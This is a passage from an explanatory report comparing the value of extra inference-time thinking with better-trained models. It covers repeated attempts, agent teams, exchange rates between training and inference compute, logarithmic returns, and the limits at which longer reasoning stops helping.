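The explanation extends the repeated-attempt formula from success and failure to scores. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is μ + σ × a(N). The multiplier a(N) is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before. On a machine-learning task, one agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, and one team of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives:

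- best of a hundred agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 82
- best of ten teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92

The teams' measured advantage on this task was 17%, a little more than the 13% that these figures imply. The formula was less reliable on other tasks. It predicted the right winner on 9 of the 12 tasks.

A single team of a hundred agents gets only one attempt, so it has to rely on a high average result, and the average did not keep rising with team size. Agents in a team copied one another's best work. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team, but it leads a large one to settle on a single approach. The evidence on large teams is thin, with one to five runs at each size. In the largest teams, the forum's index also listed only new and unread posts.

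The same experiments directly compare giving an agent more time with adding a second agent, though on only one task. Lone agents averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for 6 hours, the same total agent time as one working for 12, scored 5.4 points higher than a lone agent. An agent running twice as fast would have fitted 12 hours of work into 6 and gained almost nothing, so on this task a second agent helped far more than doubling the speed would have.

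On a task made of dependent steps, a team of agents tends to do worse than a single agent with the same total budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested questions that require finding one fact before looking for the next. They gave one agent and several kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens. At all but the smallest budget, the single agent was the best or statistically level with the best. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39%, against 38% for the best kind of team.

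Tran and Kiela attribute this to agents having to summarise the work they pass on. A summary cannot contain more information about the right answer than the full work, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with the full work. But real models overlook things in long or cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the text is bad enough that dividing and filtering it becomes worthwhile.

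*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider comparison of 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with matched tools, prompts and computing budgets. The kind of task made the largest difference. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, the best team design scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move constrains the next, every team design scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Bostrom expected this pattern. But the formula fitted to the results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the kind of task is far from a complete guide.

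### Can a fast mind do whatever a crowd can?

Katja Grace argued in her 2014 reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 5*, that a speed intelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. A collective has to split a task into parts that its members can do at the same time. It usually spends more effort on communication, and it cannot finish any single part as quickly as a fast mind could. A fast mind can always do the parts one after another, and it can also speed up a chain of steps that each depend on the last, which a collective cannot.

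Grace herself offered the counterexample that groups often get more useful thinking done than one person could, because their members have different knowledge and approaches. But she argued that this diversity isn't unique to collectives, since a single fast system could also take different approaches at different times.

Her reply works well for copies of one language model. Because the copies all have the same weights, one fast copy making ten attempts in a row can get the same variety as ten slow copies. Each attempt has to start without the earlier ones in view, since models that can see their previous answers tend to repeat them. The reply is weaker against a collective whose members have learned different things. Starting again doesn't produce that kind of variety, so the fast mind would first have to learn what the others know, and extra speed helps only if it is able to learn it.

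## How much extra thinking is worth as much as a better model?

Quality has no unit, so researchers ask how much extra inference compute a weaker model needs to match a stronger one. The answer is an exchange rate between thinking longer and having a better model. Most studies measure a model's strength by its training compute, because people can look that up or estimate it.

### Training against search in a board game

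An early measurement came from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained Hex programs with the method used by AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind. A neural network learns by playing against itself, and during a game it searches ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. Searching for longer corresponds to a longer chain of thought.

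For play of the same strength, Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about 15 times as much search. As a formula, programs of equal strength roughly satisfy:

search compute × (training compute)^1.18 = constant

The exponent is 1.18 because 10^1.18 is about 15. A program with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much search to play as well.

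Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, since a program spends vastly less compute on one move than on its training. His explanation was that search only has to improve the current move, while training has to improve play in every position the program might face.

The gap is just as wide in language models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and producing one token with it takes about 3 × 10¹¹, a trillionth as many. Using 15 times as much computation per token costs almost nothing for one question, but it is very expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

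*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines similar trades across five techniques: search, chains of thought, repeated attempts, pruning (deleting weights that matter little) and choosing between a large model and a smaller one trained for longer. The paper's rule of thumb is that each technique can cut one kind of compute tenfold by using somewhat more than ten times as much of the other. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote many programs for each problem and filtered them, and with that method about 30 times the inference compute made up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

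Combining techniques usually saves less than their separate savings would suggest, because many of them work in the same way. Villalobos and Atkinson thought combinations could reduce training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, and they estimated that successive GPT generations differ in training compute by a factor of about 100.

They made an exception for tasks where checking an answer takes little compute. On those, a developer might be able to use a thousand times less training compute by using a million times more inference compute. That is a worse rate than in Hex, since 100 times the inference replaces ten times the training, but the trade works over a much wider range. They expected few economically important tasks to be of this kind, and suggested hacking and chip design as examples.

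The survey came out before reasoning models and treated a chain of thought as something a model either writes or doesn't, so it doesn't estimate how much a longer chain is worth.

### When the larger model wins

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares a version of Google's PaLM 2 that could think for longer with a model that had about 14 times as many weights but answered straight away. The test used 500 competition maths problems.

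Snell and colleagues tested two ways for the smaller model to do extra thinking. In the first, they trained it to write a series of attempts, each trying to correct the last. In the second, another model scored every step of a solution, and the system extended the partial solutions that scored best. They sorted the problems into five bands of difficulty by how often the smaller model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, then chose the best settings for each band. With these settings, the model could outperform simple repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute.

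For a fair comparison, the two sides had to use the same total compute, including training. Suppose that the larger model is M times the size of the smaller, and that a model writes R tokens over its working life for each token of text it trained on. A token takes about three times as much compute in training as in answering. The smaller model can then multiply its normal compute per answer by this factor before its total matches the larger model's:

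M + 3(M − 1) ÷ R

The first term is there because each token from the smaller model costs M times less. The second is the saving on training, spread over all the answers. With M = 14, the three values of R that the researchers used give:

| Tokens written per training token (R) | Times the normal compute per answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

A model can think about each question for 258 times as long as usual if it answers few questions, but only 16 times as long if it answers many, because the saving on training is then spread over too many questions to matter.

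When the load was light, extra thinking generally beat the larger model on easy and medium problems. The larger model tended to win on hard problems and under heavy loads. On the hardest group of problems, extra thinking helped the smaller model very little at any budget, so it could not have caught up. The comparison favors the smaller model because the larger one was not given extra thinking, and because it leaves out the compute for the 2,048 attempts used to judge each problem's difficulty.

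*FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much use it takes for extra attempts at each problem to cancel the compute saved by stopping training early. It tested TinyLlama, a very small open model, on a set of programming problems. A partly trained copy with eight attempts per problem matched the fully trained model with one attempt, using 92% less training compute. A problem counted as solved if any of the eight programs passed the tests, so the result applies only where something can check the answers.

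The developer comes out ahead as long as:

tokens written ≤ 6(1 − r) ÷ (λ − 1) × training tokens

Here r is the fraction of the full training compute that the developer uses, and λ is the factor by which the compute for each answer increases. The 6 is the researchers' estimate of how many times as much compute a token takes in training as in answering, and using Snell's figure of 3 would halve the limit. With 40% of the full training compute, answers that take eight times as much compute, and 3 trillion training tokens, the limit is 1.54 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 billion answers of 1,024 tokens each. A service that answered 300 million questions a day would reach it in five days.

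A developer who knows how a model will be used can also choose its size to suit. The usual guide, called the Chinchilla rule after a DeepMind model, is to train on about 20 tokens of text per weight. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fits formulas to 106 small models, covering the number of attempts per question as well as model size and training text. On a fixed inference budget, a model with 7 billion weights gets ten attempts for every one that a model with 70 billion gets. With attempts included, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more text per weight than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Roberts and colleagues then trained such models, which did better than models built to the Chinchilla rule. All of these models had fewer than a billion weights, and a question again counted as solved if any attempt was right.

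### The rate for recent models

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used the published scores of recent models to estimate how much extra thinking makes up for less training compute. He wanted to know because some proposals for regulating AI limit training compute, and developers could get around such limits if longer thinking were an easy substitute. One of his benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70% on it, the best models trained with around 10²⁵ operations used about 111,300 tokens, while the best trained with around 10²⁴ used 1.6 million.

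Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14. That is very close to the rate Jones found in Hex.

The factor is measured in tokens, and a token from a larger model takes more compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the training compute has about three times as many weights, so each of its tokens takes about three times as much compute. Fourteen times the tokens from the smaller model would then take only four or five times the compute. The token figure matters to someone racing a deadline on faster chips, and the compute figure matters to someone paying for the chips.

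| Source | Where it applies | Extra inference that matches ten times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex programs | 15 times the compute |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | AlphaCode, repeated attempts | about 30 times the compute |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Tasks with cheap checks | about 100 times the compute |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Science questions | 14 to 25 times the tokens |

These rates convert a speedup into an equivalent increase in training compute. OpenAI's fast mode writes up to 14 times as many tokens in the same time, which is equivalent to about nine times the training compute at Jones's rate and about six times at AlphaCode's. Matching the hundredfold increase in training compute between GPT generations would take a speedup of 225 at Jones's rate and about 1,000 at AlphaCode's. These estimates assume that the model can use all the extra tokens, which is false for many tasks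 and for any model beyond some length. Vinge's millionfold speedup is far outside the range anyone has measured, except perhaps for tasks where answers are easy to check.

The rate also varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score also rose about five times as much with each extra token, so the smaller model fell further behind as both thought for longer. On a test of work with software tools, the smaller model gained at least as much per token. In general, the larger model's advantage was greater on harder benchmarks. Snell and colleagues likewise found that thinking is a poor substitute for training on problems that are hard for the model.

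### One scale for models and thinking levels

Another approach measures how far a higher thinking level moves a model up a ranking of models, without accounting for compute. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) did this at Meta in *GIM*, using the Grounded Integration Measure, a test of 820 original problems that need little specialist knowledge but require several kinds of reasoning at once. One is the old puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, with weight limits that rule out the textbook solution. Another is to identify the building that hosted a meeting described in a letter dated October 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States didn't introduce until 1963, so the meeting probably never took place.

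Patel and colleagues scored the models using item response theory, a method from educational testing. A plain percentage depends on which questions someone answered, so a student who gets 60% on a hard paper may be better than one who gets 70% on an easy paper. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty together, finding the values that best explain who did well on which questions.

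In its common two-parameter form, the chance p of a right answer satisfies:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a × (θ − b)

The logarithm is natural. θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a = 1, the chance of a correct answer is 73% for someone one unit above the question's difficulty and 27% for someone one unit below.

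The version that Patel and colleagues used predicts a partial-credit score instead of the chance of a correct answer. It also adjusts for how lenient each of the five AI judges is, since their average marks differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. It treats answers that never arrived as missing, not wrong. This mattered for GPT 5.4, because 2.3% of its attempts at the highest setting failed for technical reasons. Those failures pulled its plain average below its average at the next setting down, but the ability scale put the two settings in the right order.

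Patel and colleagues then treated each pair of model and thinking level as a separate test-taker. GPT 5.4 at low and GPT 5.4 at high each got their own ability estimate, just as two different models would, so the value of more thinking and the value of a better model come out in the same unit. Six models gained most between low and high:

| Developer | Model | Gain in ability, low to high |
|---|---|---|
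| Anthropic | Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.92 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.65 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.88 |
| OpenAI | GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.74 |
| OpenAI | GPT 5.4 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI | GPT 5 | 0.62 |

The researchers compare these gains to the gap between two frontier models. On a question with a = 1 that a model gets right half the time, the gains would raise its chances to between 65% and 71%. The whole leaderboard, from weakest to strongest, spans about three units. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored about one unit lower with thinking off than at its medium thinking level.

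GPT 5.4 Pro, near the top of the leaderboard, gained only 0.012 units between its high and highest settings, well within the margin of error. That is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 50.3% on the same kind of question. Developers have since released stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and this result may not hold for them. Companies also choose their own labels for these settings, so a step from low to high can mean a different amount of compute for each model. The scale shows that a higher setting can be worth as much as a better model, but it doesn't measure how much extra compute that takes.

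The gains depended on the type of problem:

| Type of problem | Gain, low to medium | Gain, medium to high |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

At the second step, world knowledge and spatial problems had similar gains, at 0.12 to 0.13. A low gain makes sense for world knowledge, since a model that never learned a fact is unlikely to work it out by writing more. Logical problems kept most of their gain at the second step, while spatial problems lost most of theirs. An average exchange rate for a whole test hides these differences.

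### Logarithmic returns

Patel and colleagues also found that the number of tokens models use on a problem grows roughly exponentially with its difficulty. Each further unit of difficulty multiplies the tokens by about the same factor, instead of adding a fixed number. This is the usual pattern in studies of inference compute, which show logarithmic returns:

score = A + B × log₁₀(compute)

A and B are constants for a given model and test. Each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. This is equivalent to the fixed gain per doubling that gave the fast copy its 17 extra points.

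OpenAI's chart for o1 is a well-known example. On AIME, the olympiad qualifying exam, 100 times as much inference compute took the score from about 20% to about 80%. That is 30 points for each tenfold increase, so every ten points multiply the compute by about 2.15:

| Score | Compute (20% = 1) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 |
| 30% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 60% | 22 |
| 70% | 46 |
| 80% | 100 |

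The last ten points cost 54 units, which is more than the cost of getting all the way from nothing to 70%.

Charts of these results usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. The curve then looks like a straight line, and readers can easily miss how steeply compute is rising. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that repeated guessing also produces a nearly straight stretch on such a chart, so a straight line doesn't prove that a model is using its extra tokens cleverly.

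Returns to training compute look much the same. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) gave models chains of thought containing deliberate mistakes, to see whether they could recover. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of training compute, and models with more training needed fewer tokens to solve the same number of problems. If both returns are logarithmic, then:

score = A + B × log(inference compute) + C × log(training compute)

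At any fixed score, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute always takes the same multiple of inference compute, 10^(C/B). A single exchange rate can therefore describe Hex, where C/B is 1.18, over a wide range of budgets. The formula and the exchange rate fail once either curve flattens.

### How much of recent progress is just longer thinking?

The first reasoning models scored far higher than the models they were built from. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (3 October 2025), Ord tried to split that gain into what training adds when the model writes the same number of tokens as before and what the model gains by writing more.

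He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. Using test results from the research group Epoch AI, he drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token counts. The older model's score lay slightly below that line. The vertical gap is the gain at the same token count, and the rise along the line from there is the gain from longer thinking.

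| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad practice) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longer chains of thought used about 30 times as many tokens. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to training and half to longer thinking. They credited training with everything Sonnet 3.7 gained with its thinking mode off, although in that mode it still wrote about twice as much as the older model. Ord's method corrects for this extra length.

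The split covers only one pair of models from one company, and Ord had to guess which model Sonnet 3.7 started from. The two parts are also not independent, because training taught the model to make use of 30 times as many tokens. The 82% is therefore what longer thinking added after that training, and the older model could not have gained it just by running faster.

Ord concluded that much of the gain requires extra computation on every question. He also argued that further training by reinforcement learning improves performance little for the compute it uses. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much of that training raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training, compared with 100 times as much inference.

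Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer chains of thought account for much of the gain, but disputes that the cost will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at its low setting needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that pace, the tenfold cost of a long chain of thought disappears in a year or so, although the newest abilities will always be expensive at first.

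Epoch AI warns that this trend may overstate real progress, because small models that learn from larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. It also thinks the evidence for the figure of 10,000 is weak. OpenAI published its chart without numbers on the compute axis, and smaller experiments suggest that better training methods can more than double the slope.

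In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a gain should count as coming from longer thinking only when a model's cost rises as a share of the human cost of the same job. A person also needs more time and pay for a longer job, so a model that uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long has not become more expensive relative to a human. He suspects that most progress in 2025 consisted of models completing longer jobs at a similar share of the human cost. Gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were a likely exception.

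His argument also affects how to interpret logarithmic returns. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of problems that need 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Each doubling of the budget then solves the same number of extra problems, so the score rises with the logarithm of compute. But the longest job the model can finish doubles each time, as it would for a person given twice as long. A logarithmic score can therefore come from the mix of problem lengths in a test, as well as from extra thinking helping the model less and less.

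Greenblatt illustrates this with invented data, so for now it is an untested hypothesis about 2025. One test would be to compare how fast the cost of running models on long jobs has grown with how fast the length of those jobs has grown. If the cost has grown faster, some of the progress comes from longer thinking.

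## Where does extra thinking stop helping?

Extra thinking can substitute for more training only up to a model's ceiling, the level of difficulty beyond which it fails however long it thinks. If every model has a ceiling, then problems above it require a better model, and greater speed cannot make up for the lack of quality.

In principle, a language model with unlimited time could solve almost any problem, provided something can recognise a right answer. Nearly every possible token has some probability, however small, so even a weak model will eventually write a right answer if it keeps trying. In practice, a model reaches a ceiling when success would take far too long or when nothing can recognise the right answer.

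Most reported limits on extra thinking have one of four causes. The model may lack knowledge that the problem requires. It may be so unlikely to come up with the right idea that no realistic number of attempts is enough. There may be no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Or the model's reasoning may go wrong over a long chain of thought.

### Missing knowledge

A longer chain of thought rarely supplies a fact the model never learned, as the small gains on world knowledge in the GIM test suggested.

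*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared answers with and without a chain of thought on five common tests. The three models had 7 to 32 billion weights, and none was a reasoning model. On most tests, they answered each question once within 32 or 64 tokens and once with up to 2,048 tokens to work step by step.

| Test | Accuracy without a chain of thought | Change with one (points) |
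|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 14% to 40% | +54 to +68 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 5% to 32% | +55 to +68 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 52% to 74% | −29 to +23 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 69% to 82% | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82% to 95% | 0 to +3 |

Kurtulush explains the pattern by assigning the benchmarks to complexity classes. MMLU and ARC-Challenge go into TC⁰, where a transformer might need no written steps, and HumanEval goes into L, whose problems need little working memory. The two maths tests count as P-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most theorists believe such problems cannot be split into parallel parts.

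These assignments don't hold up well. Complexity classes concern inputs that grow without limit, but these tests are fixed lists of questions. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, and a large enough lookup table could answer all of them. The maths tests are P-complete in this scheme because they involve applying one function after another. But that only requires remembering the latest result, which puts the task in L, alongside HumanEval.

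Kurtulush also had another language model sort 964 of the questions independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of labels agreed at 0.29, far below the target of 0.7 set in advance. Some of the disagreements were harmless because they were between types within TC⁰. But the second model also moved most HumanEval questions from L to the group Kurtulush calls P-complete.

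A simpler finding, which does not depend on the classes, is that a chain of thought helped most on problems with many steps. On MATH, the largest model answered 46% of one-equation problems correctly without a chain of thought, but only 15% of problems with seven or more equations. With a chain of thought, it scored between 83% and 88% regardless of the number of equations.

One model could have gained 31 points on MMLU but gained only 2.5, so most of its errors probably came from missing knowledge. ARC-Challenge is weaker evidence, since the models already had nearly full marks and, as Kurtulush notes, may have seen the questions in training. The study also compares some thinking with almost none, so it cannot show where long thinking stops helping.

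Knowledge can limit puzzle-solving too. The ARC Prize foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles that people find easy (unrelated to ARC-Challenge). According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on that year's contest, AI reasoning was still limited by how much of the relevant knowledge a model's training had covered. A model can get around this limit by looking things up or training on more material, but a faster chip only lets it search its existing knowledge more quickly.

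### Ideas that almost never come up

Suppose a proof requires one idea that takes 20 tokens to write, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of picking each token correctly. Its chance of writing the whole idea in one attempt is 10⁻²⁰. At 750 tokens a second, the speed of OpenAI's fast mode, the model could make 37.5 attempts a second and would need about 85 billion years on average. A model a million times faster would still need 85,000 years.

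If further training raises the chance for each token to one in two, the expected time falls to less than eight hours at the original speed. The chance of producing the whole idea is the product of the chances for its 20 tokens. Training raises every one of those chances, while speed only multiplies the number of attempts.

A good check can help nearly as much. If the untrained model could check after every five tokens whether it was on the right track, it would need about 100,000 attempts for each of four stages. At five tokens per attempt, this would take about 45 minutes. So a model may be able to solve a problem that looks far too hard for it if it can confirm partial progress.

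We don't know these probabilities for real models, so people argue from examples. In the 2024 forum discussion that produced the estimate of 300 times human speed, one participant said that no amount of inference compute could make GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, solve AIME problems. Another replied that GPT-2 had never been trained to use a chain of thought. A third doubted that a short course of such training would be enough, and expected that a model of GPT-2's size would need far more training compute overall to do well. None of the three disputed that GPT-2 as released would fail, but they differed over how much training it would take to change that.

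### Twenty years on one problem

The participant who made the speed estimate also argued from human experience that if a less capable person has worked for 20 years without solving a hard problem that takes a capable person a month, another 20 years will probably not help. The same should be true of a model that reasons less well than the capable person, so its success rate should level off as thinking time increases.

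At the human pace assumed in the speed estimate, 20 years of thought is about 210 million tokens, which a model writing 100 tokens a second would produce in 24 days. On this view, a model that can solve a hard problem at all will probably solve it sooner than a person would, and a model that is still stuck after a month would gain little from a second.

Another participant called this example a strawman because returns to thinking are logarithmic, and going from 20 years to 40 is only one doubling. At the five points per doubling used earlier, that would add five points, so even someone with no ceiling would seldom succeed in the second 20 years after failing in the first. The participant thought it fairer to ask whether someone who fails for 100 months could succeed in 10,000. That is 6.6 doublings, or about 33 points, and the participant did not think the answer was obviously no.

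Nobody can run that test on people, because 10,000 months is more than 800 years. The first participant added that the outside world would have to stand still, or the person might succeed with help from other people's discoveries. People who succeed after a very long effort often do so because the problem turned out to split into easier ones, which the participant took as a sign that it "wasn't as difficult after all".

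Another reply was that the effects of time and ability are mixed together in the human record, because the people who spend longest on hard problems also tend to be unusually good at them. The same participant claimed that a career spent on one problem is less than a thousand times as long as two hours of thinking. But forty years at 2,000 hours a year is 40,000 times as long, so human experience covers a wider range of thinking times than they claimed.

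The human cases can't show whether the curve goes flat or keeps rising logarithmically, because both predict that few people will succeed between year 20 and year 40. Models make a longer test possible. Ten thousand months of thinking at the human pace is about 9 billion tokens, which OpenAI's fast mode could write in four and a half months with no new information from outside. But no current model can take that much text into account at once, so it would have to work from notes or summaries, and the result would depend on how well it kept them.

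### Answers that nobody can check in time

When a test or a proof checker is available, extra attempts are useful even if most of them fail. Without one, a model may produce a better answer and have no way to tell that it is better. Stock prediction is an extreme case, because the outcome is known only days later and depends heavily on luck.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested whether more reasoning effort leads to better trades. They used three small, inexpensive models, DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model scored 100 US stocks on how well it expected them to do over the next five days. A fixed program then bought the top ten and bet against the bottom ten, paying 0.1% of each trade's value. The models received price and volume data, news, or news with the company names removed.

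The main comparison, for each model and kind of input, was between low effort and the least effort the model allowed. None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs. Six estimates were positive and three negative, and all nine margins of error included zero.

The margins of error were also wide. The largest estimate was a gain of 0.06 percentage points a day, or about 15 points over a year of 250 trading days. Its 95% interval ran from a loss of 18 points a year to a gain of 49. Chen and Wang therefore call the results inconclusive and do not claim that the effect is zero.

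Reasoning did harm in one case. When the experiment was repeated three times on 48 of the dates, DeepSeek's model did worse on the news without company names at low effort than with no reasoning. The loss was about 0.09 points a day, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.16, and it appeared in all three repeats. The model's maximum setting didn't beat no reasoning either.

The amount of extra thinking differed widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 371,000 reasoning tokens across roughly 4,000 low-effort tasks. That is about 92 tokens per task, or fewer than four for each of the 25 stocks it had to score, so its results provide little evidence about long thinking. DeepSeek's model averaged about 22,000 tokens per task with reasoning switched on and still showed no dependable gain.

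When models can check and revise their work, the gains may only partly carry over to new cases. In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nine current models each wrote a program for choosing Chinese stocks and could try up to five versions on market data from 2022 and 2023, which served as an approximate checker. The final version then traded on data from 2024, which the model had never seen. Compared with writing a program in one go, testing and revising raised the average score by 10.4 points on the practice years but only 5.7 on the unseen year, because some of what the models learned from the check was true only of 2022 and 2023.

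More effort didn't reliably help here either. Six of the nine models scored best below their highest effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 44.3 out of 100 at medium effort and 41.4 at its maximum. But Qian and colleagues ran each combination of model and effort only once, and scores fluctuated between neighbouring settings, so another run might change the order.

The clearest gain from extra effort came from a single trading rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.7 at its high setting and 51.3 at the next one up, where its program included a new rule to hold cash unless the market had recently been rising. The rule kept the program out of a steep fall in early 2024, but it still earned less over the year than the market average. Only one of the 38 runs, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, beat the market, by 1.4 percentage points.

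### Chains that lose their way

Extra thinking sometimes lowers a model's score. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, repeated itself until it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of a set of 500 competition maths problems, and scored 7.9%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that after GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the model's weights, the looping fell to 33% of problems and the score rose to 48.1%. But the unedited model already scored between 44% and 52% with its thinking mode switched off.

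The same experiment included Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller Google model that seldom loops. The best edit raised its maths score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The two models had nearly the same score before the edits, but Qwen could solve many of the problems once it stopped repeating itself, while Gemma probably lacked the ability.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues tested less extreme cases in *When More Thinking Hurts* (April 2026). They gave two open models with 32 billion weights each, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The researchers added "Wait" if a model tried to finish early, as Ghosal and Zeng had done, and forced it to answer when it reached the budget.

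| Budget (tokens) | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens for both models, then declined. Zhou and colleagues call this decline "overthinking", in which a model's further reasoning leads it to abandon a right answer. On an easier set of maths problems, the best token budget rose with difficulty, from about 1,000 for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

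The decline on AIME is too small to support a strong conclusion. One problem out of 60 is worth 1.7 points, so R1-32B lost the equivalent of half a problem and s1-32B about one. The levelling off is much clearer. R1-32B gained seven points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens but only about one between 8,000 and 16,000. The reported counts of answers that changed from right to wrong are too large to be consistent with 60 problems and the accuracy figures above.

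The decline might also come from adding "Wait", so Zhou and colleagues looked at long chains that R1-32B wrote on its own. Its accuracy was 52% on chains of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47% on chains of 12,000 to 16,000. But models tend to write more on harder problems, so accuracy would fall with length even if length did no harm.

Models that work with pictures offer a clearer mechanism. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) found in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* that these models take in the image early in the chain of thought, then rely more on their own text and less on the picture. With a chain of thought, the smallest model's score rose from 35% to 56% on a visual maths test but fell from 65% to 61% on a test of seeing what is in a photograph. If the model misread the photograph at the start, further writing would only build on the mistake.

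Both AIME models date from early 2025 and are small by current standards. Newer models mostly level off on tests with definite answers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes flattening as typical when reasoning time increases. The highest reasoning setting can still add a little. Artificial Analysis places Claude Fable 5.2 first at its maximum setting, but one setting lower it ties with its rivals (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Current models also control when they stop reasoning, which removes one cause of overthinking in the older experiments.

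### Ceilings that moved

An apparent limit on model performance can disappear within months. In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player works out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with a person. Members of the public could solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

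The results that ARC Prize has listed since then rose very quickly:

| Date | Model | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
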